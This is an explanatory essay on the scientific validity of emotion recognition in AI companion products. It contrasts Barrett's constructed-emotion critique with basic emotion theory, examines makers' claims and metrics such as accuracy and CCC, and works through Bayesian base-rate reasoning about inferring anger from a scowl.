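# Can an AI companion tell what you feel from your face and voice? Barrett's critique and the validity of emotion detection

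## What a companion system claims when it says it detects emotion

An AI companion is a chatbot, voice agent or robot that people talk to for company. Many of these products also use a camera, a microphone or a wearable device to estimate how the user feels, and they change what they say accordingly. Engineers call this estimation emotion recognition and have worked on it since the 1990s. Psychologists disagree about how far it can succeed. Its best-known critic, Lisa Feldman Barrett of Northeastern University, and several colleagues argue that facial movements and bodily signals do not match particular emotions reliably enough to reveal what a person feels. How much this argument counts against a product depends on what its maker claims, and makers often choose wording loose enough to cover several different claims.

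Suppose a user comes home from work and sits down opposite a companion robot, which asks how their day was. The user scowls and says "Fine." The robot replies, "You seem angry. Do you want to talk about it?"

### From the scowl to the sentence

Hume AI's *Expression Measurement API*, a service that developers of robots and voice agents can build on, illustrates the usual steps. The developer's program streams still frames from the camera one at a time. The service finds each face, draws a box around it, and returns scores between 0 and 1 for the largest faces. Some scores are for visible actions, such as a smile. Others are for 48 expressions, each with an emotion name. A scowl would presumably raise the scores for the emotions people tend to associate with scowling faces.

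A separate process analyses sound from the microphone. *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition* (Giordano, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2026) describes several classifiers for Italian speech, and the simplest is a useful example. The recording first goes through a speech encoder, a large neural network that has already learned general patterns from many hours of speech. The encoder turns each short slice of sound into a list of 1,024 numbers. The classifier averages those lists over the whole clip, reduces the average to 128 numbers, and uses these to compute scores for anger, disgust, fear, joy, neutrality, sadness and surprise. It then outputs the label with the highest score. The curt "Fine" must therefore receive one of these seven labels, since the classifier has none for "can't tell", and even "neutral" is a judgement about the speaker.

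A watch adds signals from the body. Huawei's *Accuracy of watch-based emotion tracking* explains that emotional changes come with activity in the autonomic nervous system, which controls involuntary functions such as heartbeat and sweating, and that a wearable can monitor these changes and infer the emotion. Some designs combine data from several devices. Mangalam (2026), in *Doctors built an AI stress pal that picks body signals*, described an experimental AI assistant that uses readings from a watch, a phone and earbuds to look for shifts in how the wearer feels, and tailors its mental-health support to them.

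The system then has to pass the label to the component that writes the reply. Hume AI's *Expression Measurement API FAQ*, which covers a version of the service that the company retired in June 2026, recommends that developers convert the scores into a sentence, such as "The user sounds calm but a little frustrated", and put it in a language model's prompt. This is convenient, but the language model then receives a plain statement about the user, without the scores or any sign that they described how a voice tends to sound to listeners.

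A companion system can also respond to a user's voice without first assigning an emotion label, because a multimodal language model accepts sound or images directly and can produce the reply itself. Google has offered an option of this kind, Affective Dialog, for its Gemini Live voice models. According to Google Cloud's *Configure Gemini capabilities*, the model then "attempts to understand and respond" based on the user's tone of voice and emotional expressions. LiveKit's *Gemini Live API* guide warns developers that the Gemini 3.1 live model does not support the option. An auditor can at least check a classifier's labels against other evidence, but a system without labels provides only the reply. If that reply is soothing, the cause might be the user's tone of voice, the user's words, or the model's general tendency to be soothing.

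A companion system tries to detect emotion so that it can adapt its response. *‘Cyber panda’ to offer emotional support* (2026), from Xi'an Jiaotong-Liverpool University, gives two examples involving An'an, a panda-shaped companion robot the university helped develop. The robot might play nostalgic music when it senses that a care-home resident has sat listlessly for too long, or encourage a child "when it detects frustration".

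### Felt, expressed and perceived emotion

Emotion can mean three different things when a user scowls. Felt emotion is what the user is experiencing. Researchers usually measure it by asking, and they have no very good alternative, although people may lie or lack the right word. Expressed emotion is what the user shows through face, voice and behaviour, whether on purpose or not. Perceived emotion is what observers judge the user to be feeling. The scowl itself is separate from all three because it is a facial configuration, a pattern of muscle movements that anyone can describe without deciding what it means.

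Speech researchers have good reason to distinguish between the emotion a speaker tries to express, the emotion listeners hear and the emotion the speaker feels. Giordano and colleagues used Italian recordings of 431 speakers who had been asked to say sentences in a particular emotion. Five listeners then judged each clip. Their most common answer matched the requested emotion in 79% of clips, and in only 67% of the clips where that emotion was fear, even though the speakers were trying to convey it. Neither label records what the speaker felt. Where researchers do have speakers' own ratings, these also differ from observers' ratings. El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, note that observers consistently agree with one another more than they agree with the person they are rating.

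### Four claims a maker might be making

"Our product detects emotion" can therefore mean at least four things. Each needs its own criterion, the measure used to check the system's output.

| The system detects | In the case of the scowling user | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Movements or sounds | The brow is down and the answer was one short word | A close look at the recording |
| 2. Perceived emotion | Most people watching would call this user angry | The judgements of a panel of observers |
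| 3. Felt valence or arousal | The user feels bad, and is worked up | The user's own ratings of how pleasant and how activated the state is |
| 4. A felt emotion category | The user is angry | The user's own answer about which emotion it is |

Suppose the user has a headache and isn't angry with anyone. Claim 1 is true. Claim 2 may well be true too, since strangers could easily take the scowl for anger. Claim 3 is half right, because the user feels bad but is more drained than worked up. Claim 4 is false. A system could match the strangers' judgment every time and still be wrong about what this user feels, which is what the user cares about.

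"You seem angry" is a hedged version of claim 4, a claim about what the user feels. The maker would probably argue that it is only claim 2, about how the user looks. But the natural reply, "No, I'm not," contradicts the robot only if the robot was talking about the feeling. If it had meant that most observers would call the face angry, the user would have to argue about the observers instead. "Seem" makes the statement less confident without changing what it is about. The robot's follow-up offer to talk about the anger settles the question, since there is no reason to make that offer to someone who merely looks angry. A friend who said the same words would be making the same claim, and friends are sometimes wrong.

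### Valence and arousal against named emotions

Claims 3 and 4 are both about the feeling, and people often conflate them. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant a state is. Arousal, which El-Tawil and colleagues call activation, is how activated or calm it is. Contentment is pleasant and calm, excitement pleasant and activated, gloom unpleasant and calm. Anger is unpleasant and activated, but so are fear and much ordinary stress. A system that measured both valence and arousal perfectly still could not use them to distinguish anger from fear, and those call for rather different replies.

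An emotion category, such as anger, is a named kind that covers many different instances, such as shouting at a driver, a cold silence at dinner, or a resentment that lasts for years. Researchers disagree about whether the categories or the two dimensions are more basic. Dacher Keltner, Jeffrey Brooks and Alan Cowen argue for the categories in a paper listed in Hume AI's *Publications*. They hold that emotion consists of blends of more than 20 kinds with no sharp boundaries, and that concepts like "anger" come before valence and arousal in how people experience and recognise emotions. So even on the view most favourable to claim 4, a single word may describe someone's state poorly.

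Huawei's watches show how easily a product can go from rating dimensions to naming emotions. According to Huawei's *I receive emotion-related reminders*, the watch rates the wearer as unpleasant, neutral or pleasant, combines that rating with a stress level, and looks up one of 12 words in a grid. High stress gives "Anxious" if the rating is unpleasant, "Surprised" if it is neutral, and "Excited" if it is pleasant. If the same high-level result comes up twice in a row within an hour, the wearer gets a reminder. If the scowling user is furious and the watch gets both ratings right, the screen will still show "Anxious", because that is the grid's only word for unpleasant with high stress. The sensors could support claim 3 at best, and the lookup table turns it into claim 4 without any new information about the wearer.

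In *Emotional wellbeing app*, Huawei promises that its watch face and reminders "show you how you're feeling". Its page on accuracy lists alcohol, caffeine, exercise, diet, illness, medication and the fit of the strap as things that can make the estimate less accurate. The page also says that "only you can know how you're really feeling", a sensible caveat that withdraws most of the promise.

### Correlation, accuracy and the CCC

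Makers and researchers attach numbers to these claims, and three kinds of number come up constantly.

For systems that output labels, a suitable measure is accuracy, the share of answers that match the criterion. Accuracy can make a system look better than it is when one label is much more common than the rest. If a user is angry at one moment out of ten, a program that always answers "not angry" is 90% accurate but never detects anger. Giordano and colleagues therefore score their classifiers mainly by averaged recall, which is the share of each category that the classifier identifies correctly, averaged across categories. The program that always answers "not angry" gets 100% of the "not angry" moments and 0% of the angry ones, so its averaged recall is 50%.

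Correlation suits ratings on a scale because it measures whether two sets of ratings rise and fall together. It runs from −1 (exactly opposed) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to 1 (perfectly in step). Suppose a user rates pleasantness from 0 to 6 at three moments and answers 1, 2 and 3, while the system estimates 3, 4 and 5. The correlation is a perfect 1, because each step up in the user's ratings comes with an equal step up in the system's, even though the system's estimates are always two points too high. At the third moment, the user's rating is at the neutral middle of the scale, but the system estimates that the user is quite happy.

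The concordance correlation coefficient, or CCC, catches this. It starts from the correlation and takes marks off for any difference in average or in spread:

CCC = 2 · r · s₁ · s₂ / (s₁² + s₂² + (m₁ − m₂)²)

Here r is the correlation, m₁ and m₂ are the averages of the two sets of ratings, and s₁ and s₂ are their standard deviations, which measure how widely each set spreads around its average. In the example, r is 1, the averages are 2 and 4, and the squared standard deviation of each set is 2/3. The top of the fraction is 4/3 and the bottom is 16/3, so the CCC is 0.25. If the system had estimated 0, 2 and 4 instead, its average would be right but its spread would be twice as wide as it should be, and the CCC would be 0.8. Only estimates of exactly 1, 2 and 3 would score 1.

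The CCC is never further from zero than the correlation, and in real results it is often closer. For example, Hume AI's list of publications includes a 2026 research challenge on two-person conversations, in which one task was to predict how the speakers influence each other. On that task, the organisers' baseline models reached a correlation of 0.50 and a CCC of 0.40.

A reader can't tell from any of the three numbers whose ratings the system was scored against. A CCC of 0.6 could measure agreement with strangers' ratings or with the user's own, and only the user's own ratings are about what the user feels.

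### What makers claimed in 2026

UBTECH (2026), a Shenzhen robot company, uses the boldest wording. Its U1 is a life-size companion robot that starts at 119,800 yuan, and the company counted more than 13,000 orders by launch day. *Chinese Company Rolls Out Hyper-Realistic Humanoid Robots for Companionship* (2026), an AFP story in the Deccan Chronicle, reports that the robot has cameras in its eyes, sensors in its chest and microphones. UBTECH says the robot's language model recognises "more than 20 fine-grained emotional states" with an accuracy above 90%. An emotional state is something a person is in, so on an ordinary reading UBTECH is making claim 4 about each of those states.

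UBTECH did not state in the release what it counted as a correct answer when it measured accuracy. If the company asked people how they felt and the robot matched their answers nine times in ten, across more than 20 states, that would be an astonishing result, and one would expect to see the study. If it tested the language model on written sentences that annotators had labelled, the figure would not show whether the robot can tell what a person feels from a scowl. The difference matters because UBTECH plans to donate 100 of the robots in 2026, and the intended recipients include children who grow up apart from their parents and older adults who live alone.

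Realbotix, an American maker of humanoid robots, announced a vision system in April 2026 that uses cameras inside the robot's eyes. The data it offers to business customers includes "Emotional signal capture (how they respond and are feeling)". A camera can record how people respond, which is claim 1, but how they are feeling is claim 3 or 4. The company doesn't explain in the announcement how it gets from one to the other.

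Hume AI is much more careful. The FAQ for its older service defined its scores as the likelihood that an average person would use a given emotion word to describe the expression, which is claim 2, and warned that they are "not a direct readout of what someone is experiencing". Hume AI's *Turn human expression into measurements your AI can use* advertises models "grounded in human judgment" and reports that, on a set of synthetic faces, they agreed more closely with expert ratings than any rival it compared. Because synthetic faces have no feelings, this result can only support claim 2. The same page suggests using the scores to guide a voice agent's next response, tone or pace, but the person talking to the agent will not have read the FAQ. If the agent says "You seem angry", a developer has turned Hume AI's claim 2 into claim 4, possibly without anyone having said anything false.

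A voice product can also do a fair amount with claim 1 alone. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes voice models that listen while they talk, follow "pauses, interruptions, and changes in pace", and decide from moment to moment whether to answer or keep listening. OpenAI does not claim in the card that the models detect what a user feels. If a user said only "Fine" and then went silent, a companion that relied on claim 1 alone could wait a little or drop the subject without judging whether the user was angry.

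## Barrett's theory of constructed emotion and the separate case against reading faces

Barrett has made two arguments that count against a robot's claim that you seem angry, and people often confuse them. The first is the theory of constructed emotion, an ambitious account of what emotions are that rival theorists reject. The second is a review of the evidence on faces, *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019). The review makes a narrower point about what anyone can infer from a scowl, and it doesn't obviously depend on the theory.

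### How a brain makes an instance of anger

The brain receives signals from the eyes, the ears and the inside of the body, but it has no direct access to what caused them. A pounding heart could come from an insult, four flights of stairs or too much coffee. According to Barrett and Lida, in *Constructionist Approaches to Emotion in Psychology and Related Fields*, the brain deals with this by predicting. It continually reassembles pieces of past experience that resemble the present situation, uses them to prepare the body for what it will probably have to do next, and checks the prediction against the signals that arrive. If they don't match, the brain can correct its prediction, which is how it learns. The purpose of this process is to use the body's energy efficiently.

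In Barrett's theory, emotions depend on how people group their experiences. People group some things by appearance, but they group foods by their use in satisfying hunger, so a grasshopper is a meal in some situations and a pest in others. Barrett and Lida argue that anger is the same sort of category. Instances of anger in a given situation share a purpose, but they need not share a facial movement, a change in blood pressure or a pattern of brain activity.

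Suppose the user from the last section gets home and reads a message from their manager cancelling their holiday. On this theory, roughly the following happens.

1. The brain reassembles parts of earlier occasions when someone stood in the user's way. Those occasions may have looked and felt quite different at the time. The user can group them because, while growing up, the user learned a concept of anger from other people.
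2. Those occasions come with plans for action. The brain starts preparing for a furious phone call, say, and speeds up the heart in advance to support it.
3. Along with the plan, the brain forecasts what carrying it out will feel like, such as a thumping chest and a tight jaw. Preparation for action therefore comes before the experience. Most people would put it the other way round: read the message, get angry, then act.
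4. Signals arrive from the body and the room, and the brain compares them with its forecasts. Several explanations may be competing. If the user has just run up the stairs, "out of breath" could account for the thumping chest.
5. The pattern that fits best wins. If it belongs to the user's category of anger, the thumping chest becomes part of being angry, and anger is what the user feels.

On another evening the same user might remember that furious phone calls to this manager go badly. The brain then prepares a cold, polite reply, and the user types it with a relaxed face and a steady pulse. Both evenings count as anger. Barrett and Lida say an angry person might scowl, shout, cry, freeze or even laugh, and that anger can be pleasant. They expect the bodily changes to differ because those changes support whatever the person is about to do. On this account, a scowl or a racing heart has no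 emotional meaning of its own, and a smile can express anger if the person is using it to intimidate someone.

This is what Barrett means by calling an emotion category a population of varied instances. She takes the idea from Darwin's account of species, in which individual animals vary and the "typical" animal is only a summary of them. Barrett (2022) insists in *Context Reconsidered* that emotions are physically real, not illusions. She and Lida also think the variation in faces and bodies has structure, because people's actions fit their goals, their situation and the state of their body. Someone who knew enough about all of these might predict the user's behaviour rather well.

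The theory has also changed in a way that matters for products that rate only valence and arousal. In a 2006 version, Barrett held that people make emotions by categorising a basic pleasant or unpleasant feeling. In the current version, valence and arousal are themselves summaries that the brain computes while it makes sense of its signals. The theory therefore no longer treats pleasantness as a basic ingredient, so makers of these products can't use it to argue that pleasantness is easier to detect than anger.

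Van Heijst, Kret and Ploeger (2023) reviewed the research on both sides in *Basic Emotions or Constructed Emotions* and found it patchy. When researchers asked Americans and members of a remote small-scale society to sort photographs of faces into piles, the Americans' piles matched Western emotion categories more closely, as one would expect if people see faces through learned concepts. But in another experiment, American adults had to learn three emotion categories that have names in Japanese, Thai or German but not in English, and giving them labels did not help them learn. Van Heijst and colleagues knew of no study that had tested the theory on infants, a serious gap for a theory that emphasizes learning.

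Other theorists object to the foundations of Barrett's theory. Rolls (2025), in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, defines emotions as states produced by rewards and punishments, and objects that Barrett leaves these out of her theory's foundations. Rolls also thinks that her emphasis on sensing the body fits poorly with the evidence on the James–Lange theory, a nineteenth-century proposal that feeling an emotion is feeling one's body change. Barrett and Lida write that after about 150 years of work, scientists agree on almost nothing except that emotions deserve study. This disagreement is a fair reason not to judge commercial products on the basis of her theory or any of its rivals.

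### What basic emotion theorists hold

The best-known rival is basic emotion theory, usually associated with the psychologist Paul Ekman. Ekman took photographs of posed faces to New Guinea and elsewhere to test whether people in isolated communities would match them to the same emotions as Americans did. They did, at rates well above chance, and *Naturalistic multimodal emotion data with deep learning can advance the theoretical understanding* counts more than a hundred replications since. Ekman concluded that happiness, sadness, surprise, disgust, fear and anger evolved because each helped our ancestors deal with a recurring problem, and that each has a characteristic expression that people everywhere can recognise.

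Ekman thought that anger could produce different faces. *The Confrustion Constellation* explains that each of his basic emotions is a family of related states, which vary with circumstances and with what a person has learned. Basic emotion theorists also describe the expression of each emotion as a prototype, a typical pattern around which real instances vary. The prototype for anger might be furrowed brows, wide eyes and tightened lips, but sometimes an angry person's mouth also widens, or their brows don't move.

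Basic emotion theorists usually explain larger departures by factors outside the emotion itself. The most important is display rules, the social conventions about which expressions a person may show to whom. An employee who is furious with a manager may smile because workplace convention requires it. On this account, the anger still tends to produce a scowl, but the employee hides it. People may also suppress an expression for private reasons, and cultures may have their own "dialects" of expression.

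Some current theorists partly agree with Barrett. Keltner and Cordaro wrote in 2017 that "there is no one-to-one correspondence" between particular facial or vocal cues and every experience of an emotion. The expressions that Keltner and others propose for their longer list of emotions also involve more than the face. According to *Interactions between faces and visual context in emotion perception*, a 2025 meta-analysis, newer versions of basic emotion theory make room for context but still treat the prototypical face as a signal of a specific emotion. Barrett, by contrast, argues that context helps create the meaning in the first place.

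Her main objection to the evidence for the theory is that it relies heavily on multiple-choice experiments. In a typical experiment, a participant sees a posed scowl and picks a word from a short list, such as anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. Participants can't answer that the person is confused or groaning at a bad pun. In *Context Reconsidered*, Barrett cites a 2002 meta-analysis in which 95% of the studies had used some version of this method. Western participants gave the expected answer about 85% of the time, and participants from cultures less like the United States about 72%. When experimenters remove the list, participants give more varied answers, suggesting that the scowling person is sad, hungry, concentrating or hoping to avoid company.

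A theory built on prototypes can allow for some variation, as Barrett admits. She then asks how far it can stretch "before it breaks", which is a good question because basic emotion theorists have not agreed in advance how much variation would refute the theory. But it is also hard to say which observation of an angry person would count against her own theory of constructed emotion, if anger can come with a scowl, a smile, tears or a blank face, and with almost any pulse.

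### An attempted peace

Van Heijst and colleagues tried to show that the two theories are compatible. They borrowed the biologist Niko Tinbergen's four questions about any behaviour, which are how it works, how it develops in an individual, what it is good for, and how it evolved. They concluded that basic emotion theorists mostly care about how emotions evolved, while Barrett mostly cares about how they work. Both camps give nearly the same answer on what emotions are good for, which is helping an animal respond well to its situation.

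They also concluded that researchers could use both theories, because basic emotion theory is about emotion and Barrett's theory is about feeling. Their definitions come from the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio. An "emotion" is the body's regulatory response to an external event, and it promotes survival. A "feeling" is the mental representation of the bodily changes during the emotion.

Barrett and 15 co-authors did not accept the offer. In *The Theory of Constructed Emotion*, Barrett, Atzil and colleagues (2025) argue that the split between objective bodily states and subjective feelings misrepresents her theory. They call the two theories "intrinsically irreconcilable", because their assumptions conflict and scientists would have to evaluate them by different methods. In the example of the cancelled holiday, the racing heart was part of a plan that the brain had already assembled as anger.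 The user didn't first have a bodily emotion and then form a feeling about it, so limiting her theory to the feeling leaves out half of what it is meant to explain.

In their response, *Beyond right and wrong*, van Heijst, Ploeger and Kret (2025) decline to argue about who is right. They agree that feeling is closely connected to emotion but maintain that an emotion can occur without a feeling. They think this matters especially for research on other animals, which can't report what they feel. They use the smile to show what the two traditions could do together. Across primate species, including humans, drawing back the lips and the corners of the mouth seems to appease others in aggressive situations. A human smile may accompany many different feelings and still have this appeasing effect.

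Barrett probably has the stronger argument about what her own theory says. It is less clear whether she and her co-authors have shown that researchers from the two camps can't usefully study the same smile.

Even if everyone accepted the reconciliation that van Heijst and colleagues propose, it would change little for a companion robot. The robot's "You seem angry" refers to felt emotion, which they call feeling. Its maker could use the other half of their distinction and claim that the robot detects an emotion the user is unaware of. The user's own answer could then no longer count for or against the robot, so the maker would need another criterion. Barrett and colleagues found in 2019 that no objective measurement yet distinguishes one emotion category from another in a way that other studies can replicate, so the maker would have no evidence to support the robot when the user disagreed.

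### Two opponents who may be arguing past each other

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who read both sides' books, thinks that Barrett and Ekman disagree less than they believe. In *Lisa Feldman Barrett versus Paul Ekman on facial expressions & basic emotions*, he argues that each attacks an extreme position that the other may not hold. Barrett attacks the idea that everyday concepts like "anger" correspond perfectly to inborn programmes of behaviour, while Ekman attacks the idea that facial expressions are pure social convention. Any correlation between situations and faces greater than zero would refute the idea Ekman attacks, and any correlation less than perfect would refute the one Barrett attacks. The real correlations lie in between, so both sides can keep claiming to be right.

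Ekman worked among the Fore of New Guinea with methods like telling people stories about someone who is angry and then asking which of two photographs shows anger. If people beat chance, expressions are not arbitrary. But the stories have also taught them what the experimenter means by anger, so the result can't show that they already had the concept. Barrett's group worked among the Himba with methods like asking people to sort a stack of photographs however they like. If people don't make six piles for six emotions, that counts against universal categories. It doesn't show that expressions are arbitrary, because people may not care to sort photographs by expression.

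Byrnes proposes that Ekman and Barrett are each partly right. Older parts of the human brain control inborn behaviours such as vomiting, laughing and the Duchenne smile, a smile that also narrows the eyes. Humans also learn emotion concepts, as they learn any other concepts, and store them in the cortex. Ekman is mostly describing the inborn behaviours, and Barrett is mostly describing the learned concepts.

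Byrnes's explanation of why the quarrel never ends is persuasive, but Barrett commented on the post that he had caricatured the view she opposes, and that she rejects weaker versions of it too. Her objection matters here because almost no one who sells emotion recognition needs scowls and anger to go together perfectly, only often enough. A link that is "more than zero and less than perfect" could leave a robot anywhere from nearly useless to excellent at recognizing emotion.

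### The argument of the 2019 review

In the review, Barrett, Adolphs, Stacy Marsella, Aleix Martinez and Seth Pollak assess where in that range the evidence falls. Their target is what they call the common view, that people routinely express certain emotions with distinctive facial configurations and that others can therefore read those emotions from the face. They find this view in emojis, in posters for preschool children, in the training of American airport security staff, and in Microsoft's description of a product that named people's feelings from video. They also find it in their own work. In published studies, Adolphs and Pollak had each shown participants posed photographs of scowls and gasps and described the task as recognising emotion.

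The review is for people who use emotion research, such as engineers, and assesses whether the evidence is strong enough for their uses. By its own account, it "is not a referendum" on basic emotion theory or on anyone's research programme.

When the robot detects a scowl and labels the person "angry", it makes a reverse inference, from a signal back to the mental state presumed to have caused it. Barrett and colleagues hold that such an inference needs strong support of four kinds. Roughly, angry people should usually scowl, people who are not angry should rarely scowl, both patterns should hold across people and settings, and there should be good grounds for thinking that the people in the studies really were angry.

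Their next premise is that beating chance isn't enough. Most experiments test whether people scowl in anger more often than they would if their faces moved at random. A researcher can publish a clear positive result even if most angry people in the experiment never scowled. That result would be true and interesting, but a poor basis for telling a particular user what they feel.

The factual premise is that the evidence is too weak to justify inferring emotions from faces. Barrett and her co-authors looked at research on adults in industrialised countries, people in small and remote societies, infants and children, and people blind from birth. They judged the link between each emotion and its supposed expression to be weak, and in almost no area of research did they find good evidence that an expression belongs to only one emotion. They concluded that nobody can "confidently infer happiness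 from just a smile, anger from a scowl". They write that technology companies have built systems that detect "facial movements, not emotional expressions". Detecting facial movements is claim 1, but these companies often advertise claim 4.

The authors also argue that people's faces vary too much for display rules, cultural accents, suppression or measurement error to explain, and that the famous facial configurations are stereotypes, meaning oversimplified beliefs, rather than prototypes. Their conclusion about technology doesn't depend on this argument, so a reader who sides with Ekman could reject it and keep the rest. The argument is also hard to square with their promise to stay out of the debate about basic emotion theory, since basic emotion theorists use prototypes and display rules to account for variation.

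The review covers only anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise, because these six emotions had attracted the most research. One search of the literature on facial expression returned over 700 entries for them, and fewer than 70 for a list that included love, shame and guilt. Barrett and colleagues extend their conclusions to other emotions because researchers study them with similar methods, but they say there are too few studies of how people's faces move in those emotions to conclude anything about them. A company like UBTECH, which advertises more than 20 emotional states, therefore has little evidence to rely on for most of them.

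Critics of emotion recognition often leave out the concessions in "Emotional Expressions Reconsidered". People scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance would predict, so a scowl can sometimes express anger. Facial movements are also a powerful means of communication and carry a range of social information, whether or not emotion is involved. A user's scowl may convey, for example, that they want to be left alone. The paper also says that young infants probably infer valence and arousal from faces, though those inferences may be wrong.

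Barrett and colleagues describe attempts to read feelings from facial movements alone as incomplete at best. Their largest concession is that facial movements might serve companies' purpose if researchers measured them in rich detail over time, together with the situation, the culture and the person's history. They don't say that anyone has done this.

### Whether the case against sensors needs the theory

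Even if Barrett's theory is false and Ekman's is true, so that anger is an inherited response with a scowl as its prototype, a robot's accuracy in reading anger from scowls still depends on how often angry people scowl and how often people scowl for other reasons. Basic emotion theory itself gives reasons to expect errors of both kinds. Angry people may not scowl because they follow display rules or suppress the expression, and basic emotion theorists accept that people also scowl from confusion or concentration rather than anger. Ekman became interested in microexpressions, brief movements that escape a person's control, because people manage their faces so much. A display rule can explain why the robot misread a user who was hiding anger, but that explanation doesn't correct the mistake.

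Byrnes's compromise gives the robot no more help. The Duchenne smile may be as inborn as vomiting, but Byrnes points out that an observer who sees one doesn't know why it happened. The person may have remembered something pleasant from last week.

Even if the theory of constructed emotion is true, a camera could still detect some emotions from faces. Expressions of an emotion can vary while one remains very common. If nine out of ten angry people in some workplace scowled, and hardly anyone else there did, a camera would detect anger well in that workplace. Barrett could explain this by saying that similar people had learned similar habits in similar situations. Her theory gives reasons to doubt that the camera would do as well elsewhere, but its accuracy there would still have to be measured.

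So the case against sensors doesn't depend on the theory or follow from it. The theory matters more for what engineers should try next. If Ekman is right, anger leaves a characteristic trace that people partly hide, and a sharper camera might recover more of it. If Barrett is right, a sharper camera will only record the scowl more precisely, because what the scowl means depends on the user's situation and past. The 2019 review doesn't decide between these views. In discussing measurements of the body and brain, it allows that present instruments may not be sensitive enough, which would fit Ekman's view better than Barrett's.

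Different evidence would also refute the two arguments. If researchers found a facial configuration that nearly everyone makes when angry and hardly anyone makes otherwise, in every culture studied, the review's conclusion about anger would be wrong, and the theory of constructed emotion would be seriously weakened. But if Rolls were right about rewards and punishments, or if infants felt anger before they had any concept of it, Barrett would have to revise or abandon her theory, while the evidence on how often angry people scowl would stay the same. A maker who wants to defend "You seem angry" therefore gains very little by citing critics of constructed emotion. A better defense would be evidence that users who scowl at the robot usually say they are angry when asked.

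## Inferring a feeling from a signal: reliability, specificity and base rates

To defend "You seem angry" when a robot's camera has picked up a scowl, its maker needs to know how often people who scowl are angry. Knowing that angry people often scowl isn't enough, because the share of scowling people who are angry can be low even if every angry person scowls. Similarly, someone who is crying probably isn't chopping onions, even though chopping onions often makes people cry.

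### Two probabilities that sound alike

Barrett and colleagues write the robot's reverse inference as p(anger | scowl), the probability that a person is angry given that they are scowling. Experiments on expression mostly measure the forward probability, p(scowl | anger), the probability that a person scowls given that they are angry, because researchers try to make people angry and then film their faces. In The Times' *Scientists frown at technology's ability to read facial expressions* (2019), Barrett put the forward probability at about 25%. The proportion of scowling people who are angry can't be calculated from that figure alone.

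People easily confuse these two probabilities. *Two base rates, two weights* (2026) calls this mistake the "inverse fallacy" and relates it to the prosecutor's fallacy. A prosecutor commits the latter by arguing that, because an innocent person would match the forensic evidence only once in a million cases, the chance that this defendant is innocent is one in a million.

Some doctors make the same mistake. In a standard example from *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), a mammogram detects 80% of breast cancers and correctly clears 90% of women without cancer. If 1% of the women screened have cancer, only about 7% of those who test positive once have it, yet some doctors put the figure at 80%. A diagram in the 2019 review contains a similar error. It explains "positive predictive value" as the probability that an angry person is scowling, when it should be the probability that a scowling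 person is angry. The review's main text defines it correctly.

A third number, the rate at which observers pick the expected word for a posed face, often gets mixed up with these two. It is evidence for claim 2, and it could be high even if nobody had ever scowled in anger.

### The four criteria

The four kinds of support that Barrett and colleagues demand for a reverse inference are reliability, specificity, generalizability and validity.

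Reliability is the forward probability, or how often people make a facial configuration, such as a scowl, when they feel the emotion. It has to be higher than chance. In an experiment on only anger and happiness, that would mean people scowl in more than 50% of the angry episodes. A high figure can still mislead, because someone who scowls throughout an experiment will seem to scowl very reliably in anger.

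Specificity is how rarely a facial configuration appears without the emotion. If scowling were specific to anger, people would scowl no more often than expected by chance when they were sad, confused, suffering from indigestion or trying to influence someone.

Generalizability means that both patterns hold in other studies, in other populations, and in everyday life as well as the laboratory. For a companion robot, the population that matters most is its buyers in their own homes.

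The review defines validity more narrowly than usual, requiring evidence that the people studied were in the emotional state the researchers assumed. Barrett and colleagues give the example of a 1983 experiment in which researchers gave babies a cookie, then took it away but left it in sight. The babies scowled, and the researchers concluded that they were expressing anger. But the babies might have been confused or generally distressed, and members of the same team later concluded that these facial movements went with distress in general.

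To establish validity, Barrett and colleagues would prefer objective evidence that doesn't rely on anyone's report. No such evidence yet separates one emotion category from another, so nobody can currently meet the strictest form of this criterion. That seems too strict a test for a companion. Self-reports are imperfect, but a product that claims to detect how users feel should at least agree with what they say when asked. *A Case for Moving Beyond Verbal Labeling in Facial Expression Perception Research* raises a different doubt about validity because researchers have little evidence that the expressions people label "angry" predict what a person will do next.

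The review also sets grades for reliability and specificity. It counts rates of 70% to 90% as strong evidence, 40% to 69% as moderate, 20% to 39% as weak and anything lower as no support. Barrett and colleagues adapted these grades from the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Dacher Keltner, whose *Culture and Facial Expression* (1999) tested how 40 people in the United States and 40 in India interpreted 14 facial expressions. Interpreting expressions differs from making them, and Barrett and colleagues say only that the grades would "presumably" apply to both.

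Barrett and her colleagues had dozens of studies of reliability to grade but very little evidence on specificity, because most published studies don't report false positives, where people make the face without having the emotion. Their review's summary of the evidence lists the specificity of spontaneous expressions among adults in industrialised countries as "unknown", both in the laboratory and outside it. Nobody can work out what proportion of scowling people are angry without knowing how often people scowl for other reasons.

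### From a scowl to a probability

The calculation needs three numbers: how often the user is angry, how often the user scowls when angry, and how often the user scowls the rest of the time. Multiplying the first two gives the share of all moments in which the user is both angry and scowling. Dividing that by the share of all moments in which the user scowls for any reason gives the probability of anger given a scowl. This is Bayes' rule:

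p(anger | scowl) = p(scowl | anger) × p(anger) / [p(scowl | anger) × p(anger) + p(scowl | no anger) × p(no anger)]

Suppose a user is angry in 5% of moments, scowls in 23% of those moments and scowls in 5% of the others. All three numbers are assumptions, though the 23% is close to the 22% average that *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions* cites from experiments on six emotions. The rate of scowling without anger is a guess, for lack of studies.

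In a hypothetical 10,000 moments, a user is angry in 500 and scowls in 115 of those. In the other 9,500 moments, the user scowls 475 times for reasons such as small print, a headache or bright sunlight. The user is therefore angry during 115 of 590 scowls, so the probability of anger given a scowl is about 20%. A robot that said "You seem angry" at every scowl would be wrong about four times out of five.

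If the user scowls in only 1% of the other moments, there are 95 stray scowls instead of 475, and the probability that a scowl signals anger rises to about 55%, even though nothing about the user's anger has changed. The scowl is better evidence because the user scowls less often when not angry, and most studies leave out that rate.

A better detector can have the same problem. Suppose a system using any mixture of signals catches 90% of angry moments and gives a false alarm in 5% of the others. Out of 10,000 moments, it catches 450 of the 500 angry ones and raises 475 false alarms, so only about 49% of its alarms are correct. Its maker could still truthfully advertise an accuracy of 95%. The system catches almost four times as many angry moments as the rare scowl in the previous paragraph, but its alarms are slightly less likely to be correct.

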